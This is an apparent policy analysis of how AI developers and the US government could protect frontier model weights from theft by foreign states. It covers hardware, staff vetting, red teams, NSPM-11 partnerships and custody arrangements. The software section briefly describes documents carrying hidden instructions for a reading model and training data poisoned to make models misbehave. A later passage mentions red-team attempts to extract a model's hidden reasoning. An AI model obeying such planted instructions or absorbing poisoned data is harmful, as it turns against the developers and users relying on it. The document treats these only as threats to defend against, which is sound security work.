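Output limits would heavily burden training, because developers increasingly want to spread a training run across several data centres, which have to exchange large updates. Under the draft, staff would need to carry any transfer above the limit on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might make such training infeasible, and offer a daily exchange of drives as a speculative alternative. RAND's experts disagreed about output limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to it.

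A developer can install these limits without government help, but they protect only large files. A 5,000-character repair report that the model has memorised would pass through a 1-megabit-per-second connection in 0.04 seconds.

### Confidential computing

Encryption can protect weights stored on a disk or sent over a network, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing decrypts them inside a protected part of the hardware that the computer's operating system and administrators can't read.

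The owner of the weights may be a long way from the machine and needs evidence that the protection is real. The machine provides it through a process called attestation:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip. Anyone can use a matching public key to check the chip's signature.
2. When the chip starts, it calculates a fingerprint of its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, and of the other code it loads. Even a tiny change to the code produces a different fingerprint.
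3. The chip signs the fingerprints and sends them to the owner.
4. The owner checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it has approved. If they match, it sends the key that decrypts the weights, in a form that only that chip can use.

Confidential computing is especially useful for a partnership because it protects each side's secrets from the other. With attestation, a developer could put a model on a Navy server without letting the Navy's administrators copy it, and the Navy could check that its prompts will go only to approved software.

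Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether it is safe. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could combine several approved operations to leak data, even if each is harmless alone. They suggest having the firmware accept only approved sequences of operations, or merging operations into larger programs that the developer has checked as a whole. Either approach would slow changes to the code.

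Current AI chips don't meet the draft's requirements. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code. Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chip to handle both tasks itself, so that the weights stay safe even if an attacker takes over the rest of the server.

Manufacturers also don't design their commercial products to resist physical attacks. Someone with access to a server can tap the wiring between its processor and memory. If they recover a signing key this way, they can make an unprotected machine pass attestation, and the owner will send it the weights. Academic teams recovered such keys from commercial server processors in 2025 using cheap equipment. A data centre therefore still needs guards and locks, even if its weights are always encrypted outside the chip.

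In 2024 RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing but didn't think it was ready for everyday use. Gekker and colleagues reported that by July 2026 Microsoft was working on it with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, but they still found a substantial gap between demonstrations and working services. One obstacle is that the protection also shuts out the developer's own staff, so engineers can't simply look inside to find out why a model has failed, and a security team can't inspect it during an attack.

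No developer can solve the hardware problems alone unless it makes its own chips. The security features have to be in the design before the chip goes to the factory, so a developer that wants them must persuade the manufacturer years ahead to include them.

### A sealed box for the weights

Banks and certificate authorities keep their most important encryption keys in hardware security modules, sealed devices that use a key without revealing it. Gekker and colleagues propose a similar device for AI, a secure weight module, which would hold the weights and run the model inside a tamper-resistant case. A user could send a prompt and get an answer, but the hardware would have no command for reading out the weights.

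Confidential computing adds protection to a general-purpose machine, which still has an operating system and dozens of other components that might contain a flaw. The module would have far fewer functions. It would store the weights in write-once memory, apart from the area that handles prompts and answers. A separate monitor would check that the chip carried out only valid operations. If someone opened the case, the module could erase its secrets.

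Such a simple device might also be possible to verify formally, which means proving mathematically that its design has certain properties. A proof that no operation can copy the weights to the output would be far more convincing than a long series of failed attacks. However, the proof would apply only to the design, and the manufactured device might differ from it.

The module is still a proposal. Existing hardware security modules contain fairly simple chips, but this one would need the computing power of a full AI accelerator. Gekker and colleagues report estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against the most capable states will take 18 months to four years to develop. They expect the complete module to be several years from production, and suggest that it should slow a model by less than 10 per cent.

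The design would suit a finished model that soldiers or officials only need to query. It would be much less useful to researchers, who need to retrain models and examine their weights. It also wouldn't prevent distillation, which Gekker and colleagues call an open problem.

### Two people for every sensitive action

Even the best hardware needs administrators, so Thiergart and colleagues would require two authorised people to approve any sensitive operation on the weights or the keys that protect them. They would also require two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is in the rooms that contain the protected network.

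A developer can split a key mathematically so that using it requires two employees. Suppose the key is 1011. A computer generates a random string, 0110, and gives it to one employee. It gives the other employee 1101, which differs from the key wherever the random string has a 1. Together they can rebuild the key, but neither can learn anything about it alone, because each string is consistent with every possible key. Real keys are much longer, but the method is the same.

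The benefit depends on how many people have access. Suppose each employee has a 1 per cent chance of working secretly for a foreign state, independently of the others:

| People with access | Chance that at least one is disloyal | Chance that at least two are |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.4% |

Requiring two people to approve each request and reducing the number of people with access are therefore much more effective together than separately. The real benefit may be smaller, because a foreign service that recruits one employee can ask them to suggest another, and an honest colleague may approve a request without reading it.

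Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or impractical. Interfaces that let researchers use the weights without copying them would ease the conflict.

A company can introduce two-person approval by itself. The delay is small for rare operations, such as moving the weights to another site, but it would be serious if every experiment needed a second person's approval.

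### Vetting staff

Ordinary commercial background checks usually cover criminal records and past employment. They can easily miss a gambling debt or a relative whom a foreign government could threaten. They can also miss applicants using false identities. Gekker and colleagues note that North Korean operatives have obtained American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated pictures.

The draft standard would sort employees into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. Everyone would complete a private version of the US government's security clearance form. The company would also interview candidates for the top two levels, along with their referees. It would repeat its checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

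The rules also become stricter as access increases. At SenL-3, employees would have to report foreign contacts and accept restrictions on second jobs. At SenL-4, they would also have to give notice of travel, and at SenL-5, some restrictions would continue after they left the company. Only SenL-5 staff could enter the protected rooms without an escort.

The draft's rules on outside work and travel would have covered the company that Linwei Ding, the convicted former Google engineer, founded in China. The draft also requires entrances to have two interlocking doors and more than one identity check, which would have made it harder for an intern to use Ding's badge. But the work and travel rules depend partly on employees telling the truth, which a thief probably wouldn't do.

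The government is better placed to catch such lies because it can investigate more deeply than a private employer. A false answer on an official form can also be a crime. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting has inherent limits and ask whether it can ever be good enough for SL5. State laws, such as those in California and Illinois, may also restrict how closely a company can monitor its employees.

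Government security methods could slow research badly. In *Security*, a talk she gave before the draft appeared, Thiergart (2025) argued that US clearances take too long for AI companies. She also thought that strictly separating projects, as secret programmes usually do, would impose "prohibitive productivity costs". She estimated informally that an extremely high proportion of developers' technical staff aren't US citizens, including some whom the companies couldn't replace. Excluding them might protect the current model but make the next one harder to develop.

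### Chips and firmware

An attacker who alters a chip in the factory can defeat every protection that depends on that chip. A changed circuit could weaken the encryption or reveal the signing key, and the chip would still pass attestation.

Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, even if an attacker has full control of the server. This would stop an intruder from installing altered firmware, but it would also make the manufacturer's signing key an attractive target, because anyone who stole it could sign malicious firmware that every chip would accept.

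The draft also calls for tests before a developer accepts new chips. Engineers would check a sample to confirm that the security features work, and inspect critical components with X-rays, electrical tests and analysis of their materials. Sampling can easily miss a few altered chips, though it works well for faults that affect a whole batch. If an adversary tampered with ten chips in a shipment of 10,000, testing 100 at random would have about a 10% chance of finding any of them. Testing every chip would take much longer, and some of these methods can damage the part.

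Using several suppliers reduces the risk that a single compromised company will expose everything. For example, the draft requires every link between sites to have two encryption devices from different manufacturers, one after the other, so an eavesdropper would have to break both. Using several suppliers is harder for AI chips because few companies make competitive ones.

RAND's SL5 benchmark would allow hardware only from the developer itself or an extremely reliable source. Thiergart says there isn't time to move the supply chain to the United States, so developers will need other safeguards. A developer can inspect what it buys and write security requirements into its contracts, but it can't supervise every factory, warehouse and freight company. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study that defined the security levels, proposes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the Commerce Department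 map the whole supply chain, including shipping routes where someone might tamper with the parts. He also suggests a national reserve of critical components, so that developers have a replacement if a part turns out to be compromised.

### Software

A leading AI company may have up to billions of lines of code, according to Nevo, and no team can check all of it. Developers can instead reduce how much of it comes into contact with the weights. Under the draft standard, the computers in a Weight Enclave run only programs that the company has tested, approved and signed, and block all other software by default.

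This is one of the most disruptive measures for researchers, who often change a line of code, run it and change it again within minutes. The draft bans such interactive work inside the enclaves, so each new version would have to pass testing first. Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the disruption by letting AI-written experiments run with less checking in confined areas outside the enclaves. Work on the inner structure of the most capable models would still face the full delay, since it needs direct access to the weights.

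Data can carry an attack too. A document might contain hidden instructions for the model that reads it, or examples that make a model trained on them behave badly. The draft would require all outside data to be held in a separate area until automated tools had screened it and people had reviewed anything suspicious. The draft acknowledges that the best available tools can't reliably stop a sophisticated attacker, so the requirement would delay every new dataset and provide only partial protection.

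On its own, a company can start to simplify its software and restrict the enclaves. Nevo wants the NSA to help developers audit their code, and DARPA, the Defence Department's research agency, to develop better tools for rewriting insecure programs and proving that they work correctly. Those tools could also reduce the delay to research, because automatic checks are faster than human reviews.

### Buildings

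The draft's rules for buildings come from the US government's standards for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier, normally with no windows. Staff can't bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones.

The walls also have to block radio signals, because electronic equipment gives off faint emissions that can reveal what it is doing. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose 100 decibels of shielding for the racks that run the most valuable models, which reduces a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. They haven't settled whether every rack needs that much.

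A developer could apply all these rules to its data centre and still lose its design knowledge elsewhere. The recorder that staff found at OpenAI in September was in an executive conference room. To protect conversations as well as weights, a company would have to extend the ban on devices, and regular searches for them, to much of its headquarters.

The draft allows secure rooms in cities such as San Francisco, linked to a remote data centre by encrypted connections, so researchers wouldn't necessarily have to move to the data centre. Thiergart said almost none of them would want to move. They would still have to go to the secure rooms to work, and leave their phones outside. The draft doesn't settle whether any long-distance link can be safe from the most capable states.

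Nevo argues that no existing facility can both run frontier models at full scale and defend them against such states. He proposes starting with small government-funded sites that can run models but not train them, then building full-size SL5 data centres at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these, and companies would help run them. A developer could instead pay for secure construction, but under the draft its own security chief would certify the result. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of that self-certification as an open question.

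### Testing the defences

A red team is a group that a system's owner hires or invites to attack it. Gekker and colleagues say that developers can already buy tests that imitate criminals and some state attackers, but no commercial service can fully imitate the most capable attackers. This admission is credible because it goes against the commercial interest of the three authors who work for Irregular.

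A red team has weaker skills than a hostile state's hackers, but developers can partly make up for this by giving it a head start, such as an employee's password, access to the building and a full description of the system. If the team still can't reach the weights, that is evidence that the remaining defences work. The test doesn't show how likely a real attacker would be to get the same head start.

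A security test helps only if the company fixes the flaws it reveals. Gekker and colleagues suggest deadlines of two weeks for urgent flaws and four for other serious ones, followed by another test. This takes little of researchers' time unless a fix requires a major change to the systems they use. Nevo wants the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA to carry out realistic test attacks every quarter, using methods that no private tester has.

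Between tests, a security team has to watch for real attacks. A company can do much of this itself, for example by planting decoy files that no honest employee would open. But it can't see a foreign intelligence service planning an operation, so it would depend on warnings from the government.

### Where developers stand

Developers don't publish a security level that outsiders have verified. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun some SL4 measures, and that others were well behind. She based this on her dealings with the companies, not on audits. In its 2026 study of design knowledge, RAND said only that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the practices at the lower levels.

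If Thiergart was right, most developers were at best approaching the security level meant to stop a criminal gang or a dishonest employee, which is two levels below the one meant to stop the top operations of foreign states. The estimate is 18 months old, and developers may have improved since.

In their safety frameworks, the companies promise stronger protection as their models become more dangerous. Nevo examined two of these frameworks in 2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI did not commit to specific security measures even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may have changed their plans since then.

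Gekker and colleagues, writing in July 2026, found developers more ambitious about confidential computing. They report that Google DeepMind's framework specifies it for the company's highest-risk models, that OpenAI has called for extending it to AI chips, and that Anthropic has helped publish a paper on how to use it. They also mention policies that require stronger security for models at "ASL-4". ASL-4 is a level on Anthropic's scale, which grades models partly by how dangerous they are, so an ASL-4 model doesn't necessarily have SL4 protection.

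None of this shows which security measures the companies have installed. A company can rewrite the promises in its framework, and a call for better chips doesn't mean they are in use. Gekker and colleagues say that companies and regulators still lack practical ways to check whether a developer meets the existing security standards. The Defence Department therefore shouldn't treat a framework as proof that a supplier can protect its weights. It could ask for recent test results and evidence that the company has fixed the flaws they exposed.

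### How long SL5 would take

In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security agencies. Estimates since then differ by several years:

| Source | Estimate or target | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Thiergart, May 2025 | Developers should be able to adopt SL5 within three years, and preferably sooner | The task force's goal, and her view that AI might match human intelligence within two years |
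| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | Developers should have the option by 2028 or 2029, and be able to activate it within six months | Nine months of workshops and research with developers and security specialists |
| Gekker and colleagues, July 2026 | Five years or more | Stated without a calculation, in a section on public-private partnerships |

The earlier dates are targets, and they seem to be based as much on when developers might need SL5 as on how long the work will take. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated AI researchers by 2028, which would make a model far more valuable to steal. They also say it is an open question whether suitable chips will be available in time. The five-year figure is a more believable forecast for the full set of measures, given how long it takes to design a chip and build a secure data centre. If the five years began in July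 2026, SL5 would arrive in mid-2031 at the earliest.

Without waiting for new chips, developers could limit outgoing data, require two people to approve sensitive operations and reduce the number of staff who can reach the weights. RAND generally advises companies to complete one security level before spending heavily on the next. But it advises those that need to climb several levels within a few years to start the slowest measures while they are still finishing the basic ones.

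## What the government can offer developers, and on what legal footing

US agencies can intercept a foreign intelligence service's messages, which a developer can't lawfully do. They can also supply testers as skilled as the best state hackers, and a developer can't hire people that good. In June 2026 President Trump told the agencies to start helping developers that want help.

In a security partnership, a government agency helps a developer protect its own models and design knowledge. The developer joins by choice, keeps its property and can leave.

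When the Navy buys access to a model, the contract can set rules for the Navy's copy but need not protect the original in the developer's data centre. A regulation applies whether or not the developer agrees, and breaking it usually carries a penalty.

A pre-release test examines what a new model can do, such as whether it could help someone hack a power station, but doesn't show whether a thief could copy the model's weights. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has completed more than 40 such tests, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

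One developer might sell to the Defence Department, submit its next model for government testing and ask the NSA for advice on its network, all in the same month. It may worry that refusing one request will hurt its other dealings with the government, and so join a "voluntary" partnership reluctantly. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that technology companies were pitching ideas to keep getting federal contracts.

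### The offer in NSPM-11

Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 gave four officials 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The officials are the Defence Secretary, the Energy Secretary, the director of the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the US intelligence agencies. The NSA works through its AI Security Center, which has since been renamed. Agencies must coordinate their approaches to companies only "when practicable", so a developer may still get the same questions from several of them.

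The White House memorandum lists six kinds of help that the partnerships "may include", so officials had to develop partnerships but didn't have to offer any particular one of the six. The memorandum doesn't cover how to choose between companies or what a company owes in return. Existing programmes are the best guide to the likely terms.

### Threat intelligence

Suppose NSA analysts learn that a foreign intelligence service plans to break into a developer through the firm that maintains its cooling equipment. The developer needs the name of the firm and the signs of an intrusion, but not how the NSA found out. The agency can remove anything that would reveal its source and pass on the rest as unclassified information, but this takes time and may remove the detail that makes the warning useful. It can also brief a few employees with clearances, but they can't tell their colleagues why they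 are cutting off the cooling firm.

The NSA is best placed to warn about foreign hackers, and the FBI about spies inside the United States. The NSA already exchanges such warnings with defence contractors through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. In return, the agencies would expect a developer to hand over its own evidence, such as malicious files and records of suspicious accounts. Some of that evidence concerns customers, many of them innocent, so the developer would have to remove personal details first.

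The clearest public example is the September advisory on distillation, in which the NSA, CISA and the FBI advised developers to look for accounts that use far more than their subscriptions would suggest, and for new accounts that go straight to maximum use. The agencies also advised developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare records. Anthropic had published its own description of distillation campaigns seven months earlier, so the leading developers probably learned little from the general advice. A private warning that identified a particular network of accounts would help them much more.

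### Joint red-team exercises

In a joint exercise, government hackers would attack a developer's systems while its security team tried to detect them. Both sides would then compare what the hackers did with what the team detected. The developer has to consent, because breaking into a computer without authorisation is a federal crime. It also needs to agree with the hackers which systems they may attack and whether they may try to trick employees. The hackers needn't touch the real model weights, since the developer can put a dummy file beside them and count copying that file as a success.

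The NSA and US Cyber Command have the strongest skills for this, and CISA runs similar tests for critical infrastructure operators who request them. The memorandum's phrase "joint AI red-team exercises" could also mean attacks on the model itself, such as attempts to extract its hidden reasoning. Developers need both kinds of test, though they can do more of the model tests without government help.

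The company would have to give the testers detailed information about its network and promise staff time to fix what they find. It would also show its weaknesses to the NSA, whose other job is breaking into foreign systems. If the testers used an unknown flaw in a widely sold product, the NSA might want to keep the flaw secret so it could keep using it. The government has a formal process for weighing such cases, and it sometimes decides to keep the flaw secret. A developer should therefore insist on being told about every flaw the testers used against it.

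### Government background checks

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Defence Department, carries out most federal background investigations. The Energy Department grants its own clearances. Either could in principle investigate a developer's staff as it does a contractor's.

The government grants security clearances to people who need classified information, and an engineer who looks after model weights may never see any. To get clearances, a company also needs an agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor it for classified work, and officials check whether foreigners own or control it. Clearances generally require US citizenship, which would exclude many of the technical staff at leading developers if Thiergart's informal estimate is right.

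A limited check would suit developers better. An agency would search government records for a link between an employee and a foreign intelligence service, then tell the company whether it had found a concern. Checks at nuclear power stations are a partial precedent. Federal law requires an FBI criminal-record check on workers with unescorted access to a reactor site, whether or not they hold a clearance. Searching intelligence files is more intrusive, and agencies would have to do it within existing law because NSPM-11 gives them no new legal power.

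The company would need its employees' consent, and might have to act on a warning without knowing the reason for it. That could be very unfair to an employee who has relatives in China but has done nothing wrong. People who lose a government clearance can usually appeal, but an informal warning to an employer might leave the employee with nothing to appeal against, so any such scheme should include a way for employees to challenge the result.

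### Joint security research

NSPM-11 offers joint research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone". Tamper-resistant AI hardware is a good candidate, because a single developer has little reason to pay to develop a device that its competitors could then buy. DARPA, the NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories could contribute.

Companies usually work with a federal laboratory through a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, under the Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act of 1980. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and buildings, but it can't pay the company. The company can contribute money as well as people. It normally gets an option to license inventions that the laboratory's staff make in the project, while the government keeps a right to use the project's inventions for its own purposes. The laboratory can also withhold certain results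 from public-records requests for up to five years.

A department can pay for research through an ordinary procurement contract or an "other transaction", an agreement outside most procurement rules that lets the two sides negotiate who owns the results. A developer that refuses to give the government broad rights over its software might accept the second. The terms matter because joint research can expose design knowledge. For example, a company's engineers may have to explain how its models use memory before anyone can design a chip to protect them.

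Developers can also bring security discoveries to the government. In December 2026 the NSA urged agencies to strengthen their encryption after discoveries by AI developers, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Anthropic said it had found a method that quantum computers, still in development, could use against encryption designed to resist them. The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said recent advances in AI posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography.

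CBS News doesn't connect this work to NSPM-11, and most of the benefit went to the government. But the work gives the government a direct interest in developers' security, because anyone who stole a new method of breaking encryption from a developer could use it on government messages that foreign services have already collected.

### Protecting data centres

Data-centre security is cheapest to improve before construction starts. Officials could review plans for a new building, share the standards for secure government rooms and warn against particular suppliers. The NSA knows most about networks and stray radio signals, and the Energy Department has long experience of guarding nuclear sites. CISA's advisers already survey private sites when the owners ask. To get this help, a company would have to share its floor plans and supplier lists, which would also be useful to a hostile intelligence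 service.

It would also pay for most of the work, because NSPM-11 provides no funding. Trump made the whole memorandum "subject to the availability of appropriations", meaning money that Congress has approved.

Section 4(b) addresses the government's own shortage of secure computing. It gave officials until 3 September to draw up a roadmap, which should include advanced AI facilities with "high security requirements" and a range for testing AI. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration has asked Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. That is on the scale of the "tens of billions" Nevo expects full-size SL5 data centres to cost, but a government-owned data centre wouldn't necessarily meet SL5.

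The money is also uncertain. The administration put the request in a separate $350 billion package that the Senate could pass by a simple majority. The House Appropriations Committee, which the president's own party controls, called this way of funding defence "risky and uncoordinated". The Senate's spending bill moves some of the administration's requests into the ordinary budget, but MeriTalk doesn't list the AI infrastructure among them.

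### The help that defence contractors get

The last of the six forms is technical support "similar to that given to Defense Industrial Base partners", the companies that supply the military. The NSA gives eligible contractors free services, such as scans for weaknesses in internet-facing systems and a filter that blocks connections to known malicious websites.

These services are most useful to small suppliers that can't afford a good security team. A leading developer probably has equivalents already, but its weaker suppliers may not, and an attacker might well start with one of them. Extending the services to those suppliers could therefore help more than offering them to the developer.

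Defence contractors that handle the department's controlled unclassified information must also meet its security standards, report cyber incidents within 72 hours and preserve images of the affected computers. NSPM-11 offers developers support similar to what contractors receive, but does not state whether similar duties come with it. A developer would be wise to ask before accepting, since the department could use the evidence from an incident when deciding on the next contract.

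### What was public by December 2026

Two months after the October deadline, neither department appears to have publicly named a partner company under section 4(c) or published the terms of a partnership. There may still be undisclosed partnerships. A classified annex to NSPM-11 was due by 3 September, and The Next Web noted that its contents aren't public. In August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, according to Tucker, while members of Congress criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc".

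The NSA has a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme, but its deputy director wouldn't identify the companies taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Section 5(e) also ordered a joint strategy for managing AI risks, due by 3 October, including baseline security practices for the defence and intelligence agencies. White House officials must review it before publication, so it may be finished but unpublished. It would apply to those agencies' own systems, and a developer would have to follow it only if an agency put it into a contract.

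Some secrecy is reasonable, because a list of who receives which protection would also show an adversary who lacks it. But the departments could publish the number of partners and the kinds of help they receive without naming anyone. Without that information, Congress and the public can't easily tell whether a programme is operating in secret or the departments have missed their deadline.

Politics may also limit who can join. After Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with it. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated it a "supply chain risk", and the company filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation, according to MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies*.

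NSPM-11 then made this kind of break a general policy. It says agency heads "shall", as far as the law permits, terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no vendor should be able to switch off a model the military depends on. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* also treats termination as a requirement, although MeriTalk wrote that agencies "may" terminate the contracts.

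Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for sharing threat intelligence, so an agency could exchange warnings with a company it no longer buys from. The exception is sensible because a stolen model is just as useful to a foreign state whatever its owner's relations with the Pentagon. Some contact has continued, as Anthropic was among the companies that publicly supported the government's encryption effort in December.

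### What binds and what is voluntary

| Measure | What is compulsory | What is voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Agencies must develop partnerships and a joint security strategy | A company's decision to join |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | The NSA and other agencies must measure how well models can hack | A developer's decision to give early access to a model |
| Defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 | The Defence Department must set security standards for the AI it acquires | A company's decision to sell to the department |
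| Cybersecurity information-sharing law, 2015 | Companies that share must first remove unrelated personal information | A company's decision to share |
| Incident-reporting rule, not yet in force | Companies in 16 sectors, apart from many small ones, must report substantial incidents | Answers to optional questions in the report |

NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum, directs agencies but can't oblige private companies to accept their help. It also gives companies no legally enforceable right to that help. The next president could withdraw it in a day, as Trump did with its predecessor, National Security Memorandum 25.

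President Joe Biden issued that memorandum in October 2024. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* says that it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single vendors. But Biden's memorandum also made it policy to protect American developers' AI from foreign intelligence services and to help the developers where necessary. NSPM-11 has the same basic policy but gives more detail about the help and sets a deadline.

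Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Defence Department, the Department of Homeland Security and CAISI work with leading developers to protect AI from hackers and insiders. It also called for collecting and distributing intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, according to the text in ETO AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). These are recommendations that set no deadline for this work and do not legally bind companies. The plan also encouraged developers to publish open-weight models, which a partnership cannot protect from theft because their weights are public.

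### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June, three days before NSPM-11. The order mainly concerns the risk that models will help people hack. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that agencies must create a classified test of models' ability to do this and decide which results make a model a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't define the term. Developers are asked to give the government up to 30 days of access to such a model before they release it to other trusted partners.

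A developer can refuse the early access but not the classification. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the NSA can test a model on its classified benchmark without the developer's agreement and doesn't have to disclose the result. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that the benchmark is one "you can't see or contest". The classification doesn't by itself create a legal duty, but customers and investors might treat the model as dangerous, and Congress could later attach duties to the classification.

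The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to get closer security help, but also to face more probing questions about their architecture and training data. Their answers would put sensitive model details in federal systems, which the Service warns could attract attackers. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authorisation commit a crime, which protects companies against careless officials but not against foreign hackers. The NSA should therefore collect only the details it needs and guard them at least as well as the developer does.

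The order also created a Treasury-led clearing house for information about software flaws and AI-related threats. It could help a developer fix its servers, though it mostly exists to protect banks, utilities and other possible victims of hacking. It had a deadline of 2 July, but the Treasury hadn't specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget.

The White House told major developers in August that the testing programme does not cover open-weight models. On the same day, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said the administration wanted the world to adopt American open-source AI, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The exclusion is odd for a programme about hacking, because a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model after publishing it.

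Outsiders may also learn less about the models that the government does test. Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (June 2026) refers to reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. If the reports are right, more of the evidence about advanced models will be available only to the government and, when the NSA director chooses to share it, to the models' developers.

### The defence authorisation acts

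Section 1513 of Congress's defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Defence Department to develop physical and cyber security standards for the AI it acquires, covering both software and model weights, and to apply them through its contracts. The requirement is more durable than a president's memorandum because only Congress can repeal it. It is the closest thing to a binding federal rule on how developers protect weights, but it doesn't bind companies that don't sell to the department.

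Under Section 6603 of the same act, intelligence agencies' AI policies also apply to publicly available models the agencies run in classified environments, and the intelligence community's chief AI officer must set testing standards and ensure secure places to evaluate these models, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*. The section binds the agencies but doesn't require developers to protect anything.

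The act for fiscal 2027 isn't law yet. On 14 July, the Senate failed to start debate on its version, with 50 votes in favour and 46 against. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Negotiators were still working on a joint text in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. For partnerships, the most important proposal is section 1706 of the House bill, which would extend the 2015 information-sharing law until 2035.

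### The information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange technical evidence of cyber threats with the government and each other. If they follow its rules, people generally can't sue them for sharing, and the exchange doesn't violate antitrust law. This is the main statutory protection for the first of NSPM-11's six forms of help. Without it, companies could still share, but their lawyers would want to review each exchange, which could take too long when an attack may last only a few hours.

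The law applies well to a break-in at a data centre but less clearly to distillation, because its definition of a threat excludes conduct that only breaches consumer terms of service. A person who opens an ordinary chatbot account and trains a model on the answers might fall under that exclusion. The case for applying the law is stronger when distillation involves stolen passwords or attempts to extract encrypted reasoning. The exclusion is also less likely to cover a company that buys access through an API, since it has usually accepted commercial terms rather than consumer ones.

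Congress originally let the cyber-threat sharing law run for ten years, but has since extended it only to 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations asked congressional leaders on 1 November to keep the ten-year extension. They argued that AI makes attacks faster, so defenders have to share information faster. Riley's *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law* lists trade groups for banks, oil companies and electricity suppliers among the signatories, so whether the law is extended depends on far more than AI developers.

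Section 1706 would also add a definition of AI and require the government to maintain the ability to share threat information in real time. The government would also have to be able to offer voluntary technical help to companies that use the information, which would give part of NSPM-11's offer a firmer basis in statute. MeriTalk doesn't mention any change that would settle the legal status of distillation.

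Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, says a long-term renewal must include a provision on speech, and Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) describes the result as a stalemate. Government funding expires on the same day as the law, and Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) says Congress may pass a package of temporary extensions. Another short extension would preserve the protection but give companies little reason to build expensive systems around it.

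A mandatory reporting rule may arrive in early 2027. Under a 2022 law, companies in 16 critical sectors, including information technology, will have to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has happened. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House for review by 1 October. The rule would probably cover large AI developers, and a theft of model weights would very likely count as a substantial loss of confidentiality. The government would then learn of thefts that companies now have commercial reasons to hide, if the companies had noticed them.

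## Who holds the weights on Defence Department networks

A developer can report the theft of its model only if somebody notices it, and the developer may not be able to notice a theft on the Defence Department's networks. That depends on who has custody of the model, meaning who physically holds a copy of its weights and can run, read, change or switch it off. A developer can own every copy of a model without having custody of the ones that soldiers use.

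Several parties can share custody of a model's weights. For example, a cloud company might keep the encrypted weights on its disks while the developer keeps the key. The cloud company can then delete the weights but can't read them, and the developer can read them only if the cloud company lets it connect.

### Four ways to supply a model

The table shows who normally has each power. Encryption or a strict contract can remove some of them.

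| Arrangement | Who can read the weights | Who can read the prompts | Who can change the model or switch it off | Copies outside the developer's own systems | Deployments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own cloud | The developer | The department and the developer | The developer | None | Probably Gemini on GenAI.mil |
| Classified cloud run by a cloud company | The cloud company's administrators, and any developer staff with clearances and access | The department, and potentially both companies' cleared staff | The cloud company; the developer through updates | At least one for each isolated network | Probably OpenAI's July 2025 contract as amended in February 2026, and most of the May 2026 agreements |
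| Weights delivered to government hardware | The department's administrators | The department | The department; the developer only by supplying updates | At least one for each site | None publicly confirmed |
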